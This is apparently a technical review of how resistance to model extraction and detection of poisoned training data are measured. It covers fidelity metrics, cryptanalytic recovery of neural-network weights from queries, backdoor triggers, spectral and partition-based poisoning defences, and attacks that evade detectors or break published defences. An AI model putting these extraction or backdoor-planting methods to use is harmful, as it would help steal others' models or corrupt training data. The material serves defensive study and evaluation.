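# Measuring resistance to model extraction and the detection of poisoned training data

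## What is measured, and what makes a number a security metric

In model extraction, an attacker copies a machine-learning model, or works out its design or parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), from its answers to queries or from physical traces of its computation, such as the power a chip draws. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in a model's training data to change what the model learns. Companies and governments have reported campaigns to copy commercial systems, and laws and standards have begun to call for evidence of protection. This evidence is usually a percentage, which means little unless the reader knows what it counts and what the attacker was allowed to do.

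Suppose a company sells a service that prices car repairs from photographs. A rival opens an ordinary account, uploads 50,000 photographs, and trains its own model on the photographs and the estimates it receives. It now has much of the product without having paid assessors to price the repairs. In this example of extraction, the company's model is the target model, the rival's copy is the surrogate, and the 50,000 uploads are the query budget. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make small models from large ones, and it becomes extraction when the owner of the larger model has not agreed. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sequence for chatbots, in which an attacker writes prompts, collects the responses, and fits a surrogate to them.

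As an example of poisoning, suppose a mail provider trains its spam filter on messages its users have marked as wanted. A spammer uses a few hundred accounts to mark as wanted a batch of messages that all contain the same odd phrase. The filter still works for everybody else, but spam with that phrase now gets through. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first poisoning attacks on spam classifiers to 2008 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST.

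### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

How good is the rival's copy? That depends on what the rival wanted. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separated three goals, and most later work keeps their terms. Write $f$ for the target model and $\hat{f}$ for the surrogate, both of them classifiers that give every possible label a score, and let $\arg\max$ pick the label with the highest score. The accuracy of the surrogate is the chance that it gives the correct answer $y$:

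$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_A}\left[\arg\max \hat{f}(x) = y\right]$$

Its fidelity is the chance that it gives the target model's answer, right or wrong:

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x\sim D_F}\left[\arg\max \hat{f}(x) = \arg\max f(x)\right]$$

Here $D_A$ is the task's real inputs paired with their true labels, and $D_F$ is any set of inputs the evaluator chooses for comparing the two models. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) distinguishes accuracy, which is scored against the true labels, from fidelity, which is scored against the target model's labels.

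A surrogate's accuracy and its fidelity to the target can differ widely. Suppose the target model is right on 90 of 100 inputs and the surrogate on 88. If the surrogate repeats all ten of the target's wrong answers and adds two of its own, the models agree on 98 inputs. If they never make mistakes on the same input, they disagree on 22 inputs (the target's ten mistakes and the surrogate's twelve) and agree on 78. From the two accuracies alone, we can tell only that fidelity is between 78% and 98%.

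An attacker who wants to sell a copied model needs it to be accurate and would prefer that it not repeat the target's mistakes. Fidelity, which is how closely the copy's outputs match the target's, matters to an attacker who searches for inputs that fool the copy and then tries them on the target. The higher the fidelity, the more of those inputs also fool the target.

Functional equivalence is the strictest goal: $\hat{f}(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input $x$. It does not require identical parameters, because in a common type of network the numbers feeding into a neuron can be doubled and the numbers leading out of it halved without changing any output. A functionally equivalent copy has 100% fidelity on any set of inputs, so a single disagreement disproves equivalence, but no finite test can prove it.

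Fidelity figures also depend on the task and on the inputs used to measure them. Jagielski and colleagues gave a simulated attacker the target's own training images (small pictures of clothing) and its training settings, and trained the surrogate ten times. Because training involves chance, in the starting values and in the order of the data, fidelity on ordinary test images reached only about 93.4%. It was 67.1% on images altered to fool the target and 60.2% on random noise. A reported fidelity of 93% may therefore be close to the best that learning from the target's answers can achieve on that task, and the same surrogate may match the target much less often on other inputs.

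These definitions are hard to apply to language models, which return text where a classifier returns a label, because two good answers seldom match word for word. An evaluator has to choose both the tasks and a measure of similarity. *Position* (2025), which is sceptical of progress in the whole field, attributes part of the difficulty to the generality of these models, which leaves no single well-defined task to secure. Definitions of model extraction also differ. NIST's glossary limits it to details of architecture and parameters, whereas Zhao and colleagues also count copied behaviour, so a claim that a model "resists extraction" may or may not cover copying of its behaviour.

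### Where to look for trouble

The spam filter above has a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger, here the odd phrase, is present. In their review of attacks, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list triggers as slight as a faint pattern in an image, a single word or a style of writing. Not all poisoning leaves a backdoor, since some attackers only want to make the model worse at everything. Two numbers describe a backdoor: the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears, and the accuracy on clean inputs. A competent backdoor barely changes accuracy on clean inputs, so ordinary quality testing misses it.

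An adversarial input is one designed to make a model err or misbehave, and it can work even if the training data was never poisoned. A backdoor attack requires the attacker to influence both the training data and the later input.

A defender can inspect the training data before training, scan the finished model, or screen inputs as they arrive. The items counted and the consequences of a mistake differ in each case. With a false alarm rate of 1%, someone filtering a million training examples would lose about 10,000 of them, which is most likely tolerable. A service screening a million requests a day would wrongly refuse about 10,000 of them. A company choosing among pretrained models might discard a sound one that took months to build.

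### Detection rates and the rarity of poison

A detector's true positive rate is the share of bad items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good items it flags. Most detectors give each item a suspicion score and flag those that score above a threshold somebody has set. Lowering the threshold flags more poisoned items, but also more good ones.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random bad item above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at low false-alarm rates. For example, a detector that ranks 5% of clean models above every poisoned one, and every poisoned one above the remaining 95%, has an AUROC of 0.95, but it catches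 no poisoned models at any threshold that keeps false alarms under 5%.

Even good rates at a fixed threshold can mislead if poison is rare. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If it scans 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 is poisoned, it will flag 90 of the 100 poisoned models and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. About 8% of its 1,089 alarms will be correct. In a laboratory trial with equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, about 99% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct.

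Statisticians call ignoring how rare an event is when interpreting a test's alarms the base-rate fallacy. Security researchers have known about it since a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) retells his example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false positive rate. Among 10,000 people, the test flags about 100 who are healthy and at most one who is ill. The paper's own detector of malicious computer commands had the same problem. It raised far more false alarms than its developers had expected, and they only later worked out why. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still raised a false alarm on roughly one harmless event in a hundred.

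For at least half of the model scanner's alarms to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than about one clean model in 1,100. Showing that it does so requires testing many more than 100 clean models, because a laboratory that sees no false alarms in 100 can exclude, with 95% confidence, only false-alarm rates above about 3%.

False positive rates also vary in practice, which a single figure doesn't show. *MM-BD* (2022), which introduced a widely used backdoor scanner, set its threshold for a theoretical false positive rate of 5%, as several rival scanners do. It warns that the real rate may differ, because on a standard ten-class image set the scanner has only nine values from which to estimate what a normal model looks like. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that searches training data. On one unpoisoned set of everyday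 images, the method's false positive rate could reach 3% depending only on the random seed of the training run, while on a set of chest X-rays it was zero with all five seeds.

### A score belongs to an attacker

Security researchers call the stated conditions of a test its threat model. It should set out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, according to the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). A resistance score has no meaning without a threat model, and the extraction experiments show how much the score depends on each part of it.

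Jagielski and colleagues rank an attacker's access to a model by what each answer contains. From least to most access, an answer contains the top label alone, that label with a confidence score, scores for the few most likely labels, scores for all labels, or the logits, which are the raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities. (A language model's logits are its scores for each possible next token, a word or piece of a word.) An attacker with more access should be able to make a better copy of the model.

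Budget and method matter at least as much. In one of their tests, the target was an image classifier with ten labels. An attacker who sent 250 queries and trained a surrogate only on the answers got 53.6% fidelity, and 4,000 queries raised that to 87.4%. When the surrogate also learned from images the attacker held but never submitted, it reached 88.8% with 250 queries. A provider that had tested only the first attack, and had capped accounts at 250 queries because of the result, would have badly overestimated its safety. Prior knowledge helped here too, because the attacker already had the target's training images, though not their labels.

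Detection scores depend on the attack in the same way. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports unusually low detection rates for every scanner it compares, which it attributes to deliberately poisoning only a small share of the training data. The papers that introduced those scanners used much more poison and reported much higher rates. When the poisoned share was raised to 10%, *MM-BD* detected 98% of the models with one kind of backdoor and 66% of those with another.

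Evaluators get the attacker's knowledge of the defence wrong more often than any other condition. Black-box attackers can only send queries, white-box attackers know the system in full, and grey-box attackers fall in between. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Assuming one is reasonable because defences rarely stay secret. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven published defences, argues that a credible threat model grants the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the right to send queries. Evaluators still underestimate attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent language-model defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

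A test can therefore only put an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack may succeed where the tested one failed. There is some disagreement about whether the attacker's effort should count. *Obfuscated Gradients* says that a defence adds no robustness if it only makes an adversarial input take ten seconds to find instead of one, and this seems right for that kind of attack. Extraction is different because a thief copies a model to save money. A defence that multiplies the necessary queries by a hundred may remove the reason for the theft, even if copying remains possible in principle, so extraction results should include the attacker's budget.

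### How published numbers go wrong

All of this assumes that researchers report what they tested, and often they do not. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security, from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, for nine kinds of methodological error. Two of fifteen reviewers read each paper independently and then resolved their disagreements. Every paper had at least one of the errors, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the errors they contained. Roughly half of the 72 used language models as tools for other security work, so the survey describes practice in related research and is not an audit of work on extraction or poisoning specifically.

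The most common fault, found in 73.6% of the papers, was failing to say exactly which model the researchers had tested. None of those papers mentioned the omission. To see whether this matters, Evertz and colleagues hid a secret key in a model's instructions and made 1,000 attempts to extract it. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one date-stamped version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time against another version with the same name. Compression had larger effects. People who run open models often store the parameters with fewer bits to save memory, and for one build of CodeLlama, a small programming model, this raised the attack success rate from 18.2% at full precision to 69.5% at two bits. These models are generations old by now, and the sizes of the effects may not carry over. The reason for them still applies, because one model name can cover different versions and levels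 of compression.

Of the same 72 papers, 47.2% drew conclusions about models they had not tested, often larger and more capable ones. The survey calls this the proxy or surrogate fallacy, where "surrogate" means a stand-in, not a stolen copy. The temptation is strong in this field because researchers can poison a small open model at will but cannot do the same to a commercial one.

Leakage of test data into training affected, or probably affected, 65% of the papers. That figure is uncertain because the reviewers inferred leakage from dates and public availability for more than half of these papers. When they asked seven commercial and open models to complete 100 functions and 100 commit messages from one well-known collection of flawed code, none could reproduce any item. In a controlled trial with software that finds security flaws in code, adding a fifth of the test set to the training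 data raised the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, by about 0.08 to 0.11. A backdoor scanner tuned on the same attacks used to test it would presumably gain similarly.

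## Proofs about what queries can recover from a model

For some kinds of model, researchers can prove that a given number of queries is enough to recover every parameter. Anyone can check such a proof, but it covers only the kind of model and access it assumes. It also usually gives only an upper bound on the number of queries needed, since a better attack may need fewer.

Logistic regression is one of the few cases with an exact answer. The model multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and turns the total into a probability. With weights $w$, bias $\beta$ and input $x$, the probability is

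$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w\cdot x+\beta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The equation on the right is linear in the unknown weights and bias. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that a service that returns $p$ reveals one such equation with every answer. A model with $d$ features has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ queries with linearly independent equations are necessary and sufficient to recover it.

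An attacker can recover a logistic regression model with two features from three queries. For example, if the input (0, 0) returns 0.5, the bias is $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$. If (1, 0) returns 0.731, the first weight is $\ln(0.731/0.269) \approx 1$, and if (0, 1) returns 0.119, the second weight is $\ln(0.119/0.881) \approx -2$. The attacker can then predict the model's answer to any input, such as 0.731 for (3, 1). Rounding the answers to two decimals would barely help the owner, because the attacker would still get weights of about 0.99 and −1.99.

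Tramèr and colleagues trained models of this kind on public datasets and copied each one with $d+1$ queries, 41 on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices at the time, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The cost does not depend on how much data the model was trained on.

Queries to a neural network also give equations, but these are nonlinear, so the attacker has to fit a solution by repeatedly improving a guess. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 2,225 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 98.7% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. This process can settle on a wrong solution, so recovering a network's parameters exactly requires a different method.

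### How a network's folds reveal its weights

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and applies a simple function to the result. Most work on exact extraction assumes that this function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. As long as no neuron switches between these two cases, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The slope changes abruptly wherever a neuron switches, so a graph of the output looks like a sheet of paper with many straight folds.

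Suppose one neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2-3)$ and the network multiplies the result by 3 before adding the contributions of other neurons. An attacker varies the inputs in small steps and finds a fold at the point (2, 1). Across the fold, the slope rises by 6 in the direction of $x_1$ and falls by 3 in the direction of $x_2$. The other neurons contribute the same slope on both sides, so they don't affect these changes. The ratio 6 : −3 equals the ratio of the neuron's weights, 2 : −1. The neuron's sum must be zero at the fold, which gives the bias, because $2\cdot2-1+b=0$ only if $b=-3$. The attacker cannot separate the weights from the factor of 3, but any split between them gives the same outputs.

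The attacker still has to find out which side of the fold the neuron is active on, because a neuron with every sign reversed, $\text{ReLU}(-2x_1+x_2+3)$, would make the same fold.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) turned this idea into an attack on whole networks. The attacker searches along random lines for folds and uses them to recover the first layer. The attacker then knows what that layer does to any input, and can treat the rest as a network with one layer fewer and repeat the process. Deeper layers are harder because the attacker cannot set their inputs freely. At any given point about half the neurons output zero, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attacker has to assemble each neuron's weights from several folds. Errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of one in a million in the first layer became one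 in ten thousand in the second, which was enough to ruin the third, so the attack refines each layer before moving on.

To measure success, they call two networks $f$ and $g$ $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if

$$\Pr_{x\in S}\big[\,|f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon\,\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

When $\delta=0$, $\varepsilon$ bounds the worst-case error, which is the largest gap between the two outputs anywhere in $S$. An evaluator who has both networks can calculate this bound by working out how far the parameter errors could move the output, but testing cannot establish it, just as testing cannot prove exact equivalence. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) still uses this worst-case measure.

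Their largest target was a network for reading handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 parameters. The attack took about 3 million queries ($2^{21.5}$) and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the target's by at most $2^{-24.7}$, or about 0.00000004. The earlier method of Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries on a network of the same size, but its copy's output could be wrong by as much as 34.

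The attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture, can submit any numbers as input, and sees the raw output at 64-bit precision. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need to know the architecture. Being free to choose the inputs matters a great deal, since Blum and Rivest showed in 1993 that if someone else picks them, even deciding whether any three-neuron network fits the answers is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

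### Deeper networks

In 2020, finding the signs, meaning which side of each fold was "on", generally required trying every combination, up to $2^{256}$ of them for a layer of 256 neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced most of this guessing with measurement. The attacker nudges the input so that one neuron's sum changes a lot and the others change little. The effect reaches the output if the neuron is on and mostly disappears if it is off. The time this takes is polynomial, so it grows as a power of the network's size instead of doubling with every added neuron. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters, it took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The experiment assumed that the attacker had already recovered everything except the signs.

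In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) report that earlier attacks had failed in practice beyond the third hidden layer for two reasons. Folds deep in a network give too few independent equations, and an attacker can mistake folds made by later layers for folds of the layer under attack. After correcting for both problems, they used about 300 million queries to copy a digit-reading network with eight layers of eight neurons from start to finish.

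The copy contained 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output, but for about a quarter of inputs the output depended on at least one missing weight. Liu and colleagues call the share of remaining inputs, about three-quarters, the copy's coverage. Coverage is much lower than the share of weights recovered because the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, holds more than nine-tenths of the weights. When they tried the attack on a network with 16 neurons per layer, it stopped at the seventh layer.

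### When the attacker sees only the label

A service can hide its scores and return only the winning label. This also hides the slopes, because the label is usually the same on both sides of a fold. The attacker can still look for the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes from "cat" to "dog". This surface is flat wherever the network is linear and bends where a neuron switches, so its bends reveal the folds.

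*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) introduced the first attack of this kind, but its running time grew exponentially and its largest targets had four neurons. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, then reported a polynomial-time attack and the extraction of a network with 935,370 parameters. Their experiment fell well short of stealing a model from a live service. They attacked each layer assuming perfect recovery of the earlier ones, and they calculated slopes from the network's own parameters instead of estimating them from queries. They also excluded the time needed to sort the bends by neuron, which they expected to take weeks if done naively.

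In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) challenge the claim that hard-label extraction is polynomial. They found that some neurons in deep layers stay on for practically every input, and that seeing one switch off can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth. An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, but omitting one that is always on makes the copy inaccurate, because its output feeds the later layers. To address this, the researchers propose inferring the neuron's weights from folds in the next layer.

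The same researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, have since combined all the steps in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), which reports what they believe is the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. The target networks classified digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same labels as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but agreement on real images could differ.

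The attack on a four-layer network that reads digits, which a student can train on a laptop, took about 5.3 billion queries. At the minimum price Tramèr and colleagues recorded for Google in 2016, 50 cents per thousand queries, the attack would cost about $2.7 million.

| Attack | Target | Parameters | Attacker sees | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Logistic regression | 41 on average | Probability | 41 on average | 1 |
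| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 1 hidden layer of 128 | 100,480 | Raw output | 3 million | 30 |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 hidden layers of 8 | About 6,800 | Raw output | 300 million | 44,000 |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 4 hidden layers of 16 | About 13,500 | Label | 5.3 billion | 390,000 |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 6 hidden layers of 16 | About 14,100 | Label | 106 billion | 7.5 million |

Attackers need many more queries per parameter when the network is deep or when they see only labels. Part of the jump between the last two rows comes from the researchers' choice to collect 20 times as many bends from the deeper networks.

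### How far this is from a language model

Large language models have billions of parameters. One with 100 billion is about a million times the size of the largest network in the table. Most of the assumptions also don't hold for large language models. Their users submit words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount, and providers usually run the models at much lower precision than 64 bits.

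Many language models also contain gated units, which multiply the results of two learned branches. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) notes that earlier attacks cover ReLU and some smoother functions but not these units. It studies one block of them in isolation, but in a complete model the attacker can't choose the block's input or see its output directly. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) studies attention, the component that lets a model draw on earlier words. None of these attacks has recovered a complete language model.

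Other theorists ignore the layers and work with the model's probabilities. These can be arranged in a table with a row for every prompt and a column for every possible continuation, where each cell holds the probability of that continuation after that prompt. If the table has rank $r$, every row is a combination of the same $r$ rows, and an attacker who knows those rows needs only the right combination for each new prompt. A hidden Markov model, an older kind of language model, has such a table. It moves between a fixed number of hidden states and produces a word at each step. If there are two states, the prompt affects the probabilities of continuations only through how likely the model is to be in each state, so every row is a weighted average of the same two rows.

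Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, proved that an efficient algorithm can learn any model whose table of continuation probabilities has low rank, provided the attacker can choose the start of a text and see how the model continues it. Modern language models need not have this property. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, start from experiments in which tables of log-probabilities were close to low rank for all the language models examined. They prove that an attacker who can query logits can efficiently learn any model whose log-probabilities have this structure.

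Access to logits matters here because models of this kind can contain "noisy parities". In a noisy parity problem, the learner sees strings of bits, each labeled by whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd or even, with some labels randomly wrong. Researchers know of no efficient way to find the secret from random examples, so a model's ordinary output may not be enough to learn the model.

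Golowich and colleagues believe their guarantee is the first complete one for a class of models that plausibly includes modern language models. It covers copying a model's behaviour, not its parameters. "Efficient" in this theory means polynomial, and a polynomial number of queries can still cost more than any attacker could pay. However, direct attacks have used a related property of logits to recover one small part of some commercial models, the last layer.

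### Limits on defences

Developers have built detectors that try to catch extraction by monitoring each customer's queries. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Ari Karchmer, 2023) proves that, if a polynomial-size decision tree can represent the model, no efficient defence that judges customers by the distribution of their queries can both let honest customers use the model freely and stop every extraction attack. The proof assumes that noisy parities are hard to learn even for an attacker with a great deal of computing time, which is a common assumption in cryptography. Under that assumption, an attacker can disguise informative queries so that no efficient test can tell them from ordinary ones.

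Monitoring can still be useful despite the theorem, because actual thieves may not disguise their queries, and doing so may make the theft more expensive. The theorem does not cover defences that change the answers.

Changing a model's answers also gives limited protection against extraction. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) models this defence as sometimes returning a random wrong answer, and proves that for a model with two labels, under one extraction strategy, it multiplies the necessary queries by only a logarithmic factor. An attacker can correct for random errors by repeating queries. If a service gives the wrong label 20% of the time, independently at each query, an attacker who asks the same question 25 times and takes the majority answer will be wrong less than once in 2,000 questions. The service can prevent this by always giving the same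 wrong answer to the same question, but honest customers will receive that answer too.

A provider can also limit the number of answers. *OML* (2024), which proposes a way to distribute models while their owners keep control, states that a provider who wants to prevent extraction must keep the number of answers $N$ below

$$N < c\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $d$ is the complexity of the model, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error at which the owner would still consider a copy successful, $\delta$ is the probability of failure, and $c$ is a constant. An owner who worries only about copies within 1% of the original can allow up to 100 times as many answers as one who wants to prevent copies within 10%. The formula is more useful for comparisons like this than for setting an actual limit, because nobody has a reliable value of $d$ or $c$ for a large commercial model.

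### What the theory measures

The theory lets evaluators compare attacks by the number of queries as a function of the number of parameters, and by the worst-case error of the copy. These measures suit an attacker who wants the whole model, but they are of little use for assessing a rival who wants only its skill at programming. The rival's copy might write equally good programs in different words and be unable to answer questions about medicine. Its worst-case error would be enormous, even though the rival had copied the skill that customers pay for. The rival would also probably start with a capable open model, whereas the attacks on ReLU networks start with little more than the target's architecture. None of these theorems gives the number of answers that would then be enough to pass on the skill.

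## Proofs about whether poison and hostile inputs can be found

Whether a defender can find a backdoor, even in principle, depends mostly on what the attacker controls. Someone who contributes photographs to a public dataset controls only some of the training examples, while a contractor who delivers a finished model also controls the training. Theorists have proved guarantees against the contributor, but they have also proved that no practical test can find some of the backdoors a contractor could plant.

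### Poison as an outlier

The best-known theory of finding poisoned data concerns the contributor. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) studies a contributor who adds a small mark to some images and gives them a wrong label, for example by changing one pixel in pictures of planes and labelling them as birds. The network learns to associate the pixel with the label "bird". Because the pixel alone predicts the label, training tends to amplify it in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that a late layer computes for each image. The poisoned planes then stand apart from the real birds in that representation, even though the raw images show no usable gap between the two groups.

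The defence works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all examples with one label and record the representation $R(x_i)$ of each.
3. Subtract the average representation $\bar{R}$ from each, which centres the points on zero.
4. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred points vary most.
5. Score each example by how far it lies along that direction, squared: $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$.
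6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network on what remains.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers. Nine real birds have a first number of 2 and a second that varies slightly around 3, and one poisoned plane sits at (12, 3). The average of the first number is 3, so after centring the birds are at −1 and the plane is at 9. The points vary most along the first number, so the scores are the squares of these values, 1 for each bird and 81 for the plane.

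The method ranks examples but doesn't determine whether a dataset contains poison. For each label, it removes one and a half times as many examples as the defender thinks an attacker could have planted. If a dataset has ten labels of 5,000 images each and the defender allows for 500 poisoned images per label, the method discards 7,500 images. If the attacker poisoned only one label, at least 7,000 of those images are clean, so the false positive rate depends largely on the defender's guess.

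Tran and colleagues prove that the ranking works if the two groups are far enough apart. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the examples with a given label, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

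When it holds, some threshold along $v$ has less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples below it.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the poisoned share shrinks, because a few distant points add little to the overall variance. The gap between the groups adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2$ to the variance along the line joining them. If this term is small compared with $\sigma^2$, the direction of greatest variance may reflect some ordinary difference among birds. The averages must be about 7.7σ apart with 10% poison, 24.5σ with 1%, and 77σ with 0.1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work at smaller distances.

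Nobody has proved that training always separates the groups this far, and an attacker can try to prevent the separation. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images that the network represented much like clean ones, and the detection method found none of them in most of the tests. Researchers have since applied the method to other kinds of data, including code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), but the guarantee still depends on the groups being separated.

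### Poison as an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can do without such an assumption. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a large image collection and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result was more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared. Each altered picture was still a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat, and a collection in which cats happen to wear hats could have arisen without an attack.

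An attacker may not need to alter the data, because some features work as triggers although nobody planted them. In the same image collection, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model answer "tennis ball". In a smaller collection, adding antlers makes a model more likely to answer "deer". A detector that uses only the data has no basis for flagging the hats but not the antlers without assumptions about how attackers behave or what clean data looks like.

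Each family of defences relies on its own assumption, which an attacker can try to violate. Spectral methods assume that poisoned examples differ from clean ones in the model's representation. Some other methods assume that the trigger is small, which is not true of the hat triggers. Others assume that training on poisoned examples does not help the model with clean ones.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's average output on examples with that feature changes when they add one more such example to the training set. If $g(k)$ is the average output after training with $k$ of them, the strength is $g(k+1)-g(k)$. They prove that if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin, and a linear formula predicts the effect of each training example accurately enough, the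 poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. Solving that problem exactly is NP-hard, so their detector uses an approximate search. To estimate the effects of individual examples, they trained 100,000 models for each experiment.

This assumption is appealing because an attack needs a strong trigger to succeed. They argue that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, and that a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. That argument may not satisfy a developer who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the data. The assumption can also fail when there is a lot of poison. In one of their eight experiments, with 5% of the images poisoned, a check of the assumption gave an AUROC of only 0.61. The models had already learned the trigger so well that another example made no difference, and its measured strength was close to zero. Training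 on smaller random subsets raised the AUROC to 0.99.

### Outvoting the poison

A defender can limit the damage any one training example does without having to recognise poison. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the developer divides the training data into separate slices, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a slice based on its content alone, so adding or deleting an example changes only one slice and at most one vote.

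Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, with 151 for "cat", 90 for "dog" and the rest for other labels. In the worst case, each poisoned example changes one vote from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the gap of 61 by two. After 30 poisoned examples, "cat" still wins by 121 to 120, but one more could reverse the result. The certificate therefore covers up to 30 insertions or deletions. It covers only 15 alterations of existing examples, because an altered example may fall into a different slice and so counts as both a deletion and an insertion.

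The certificate holds against every attack of that size, including adaptive attacks. It gives a lower bound on robustness, which no test against known attacks can provide. But it applies to one input at a time and does not identify any poison.

The price is accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested 60,000 handwritten digits and 50,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of animals and vehicles:

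| Training data | Models voting | Accuracy without poison | Insertions or deletions tolerated for half the test images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

The last row has no certificate that covers half the images because the models classify fewer than half correctly. For comparison, Tran and colleagues reached 92–93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network of a different design, and their attack planted as few as 250 images. A guarantee against nine such images is far too small to rule out that attack.

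Using more models allows a larger winning margin but makes each model's slice of the training data smaller. On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that models often need features that appear in only a few examples, and a model trained on one slice may see none of them. Much less accuracy is lost if the attacker can change labels but not images, because every model can then learn from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 models, this version tolerated 392 changed labels for half the CIFAR-10 test images and kept 89% accuracy.

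### Backdoors planted by the trainer

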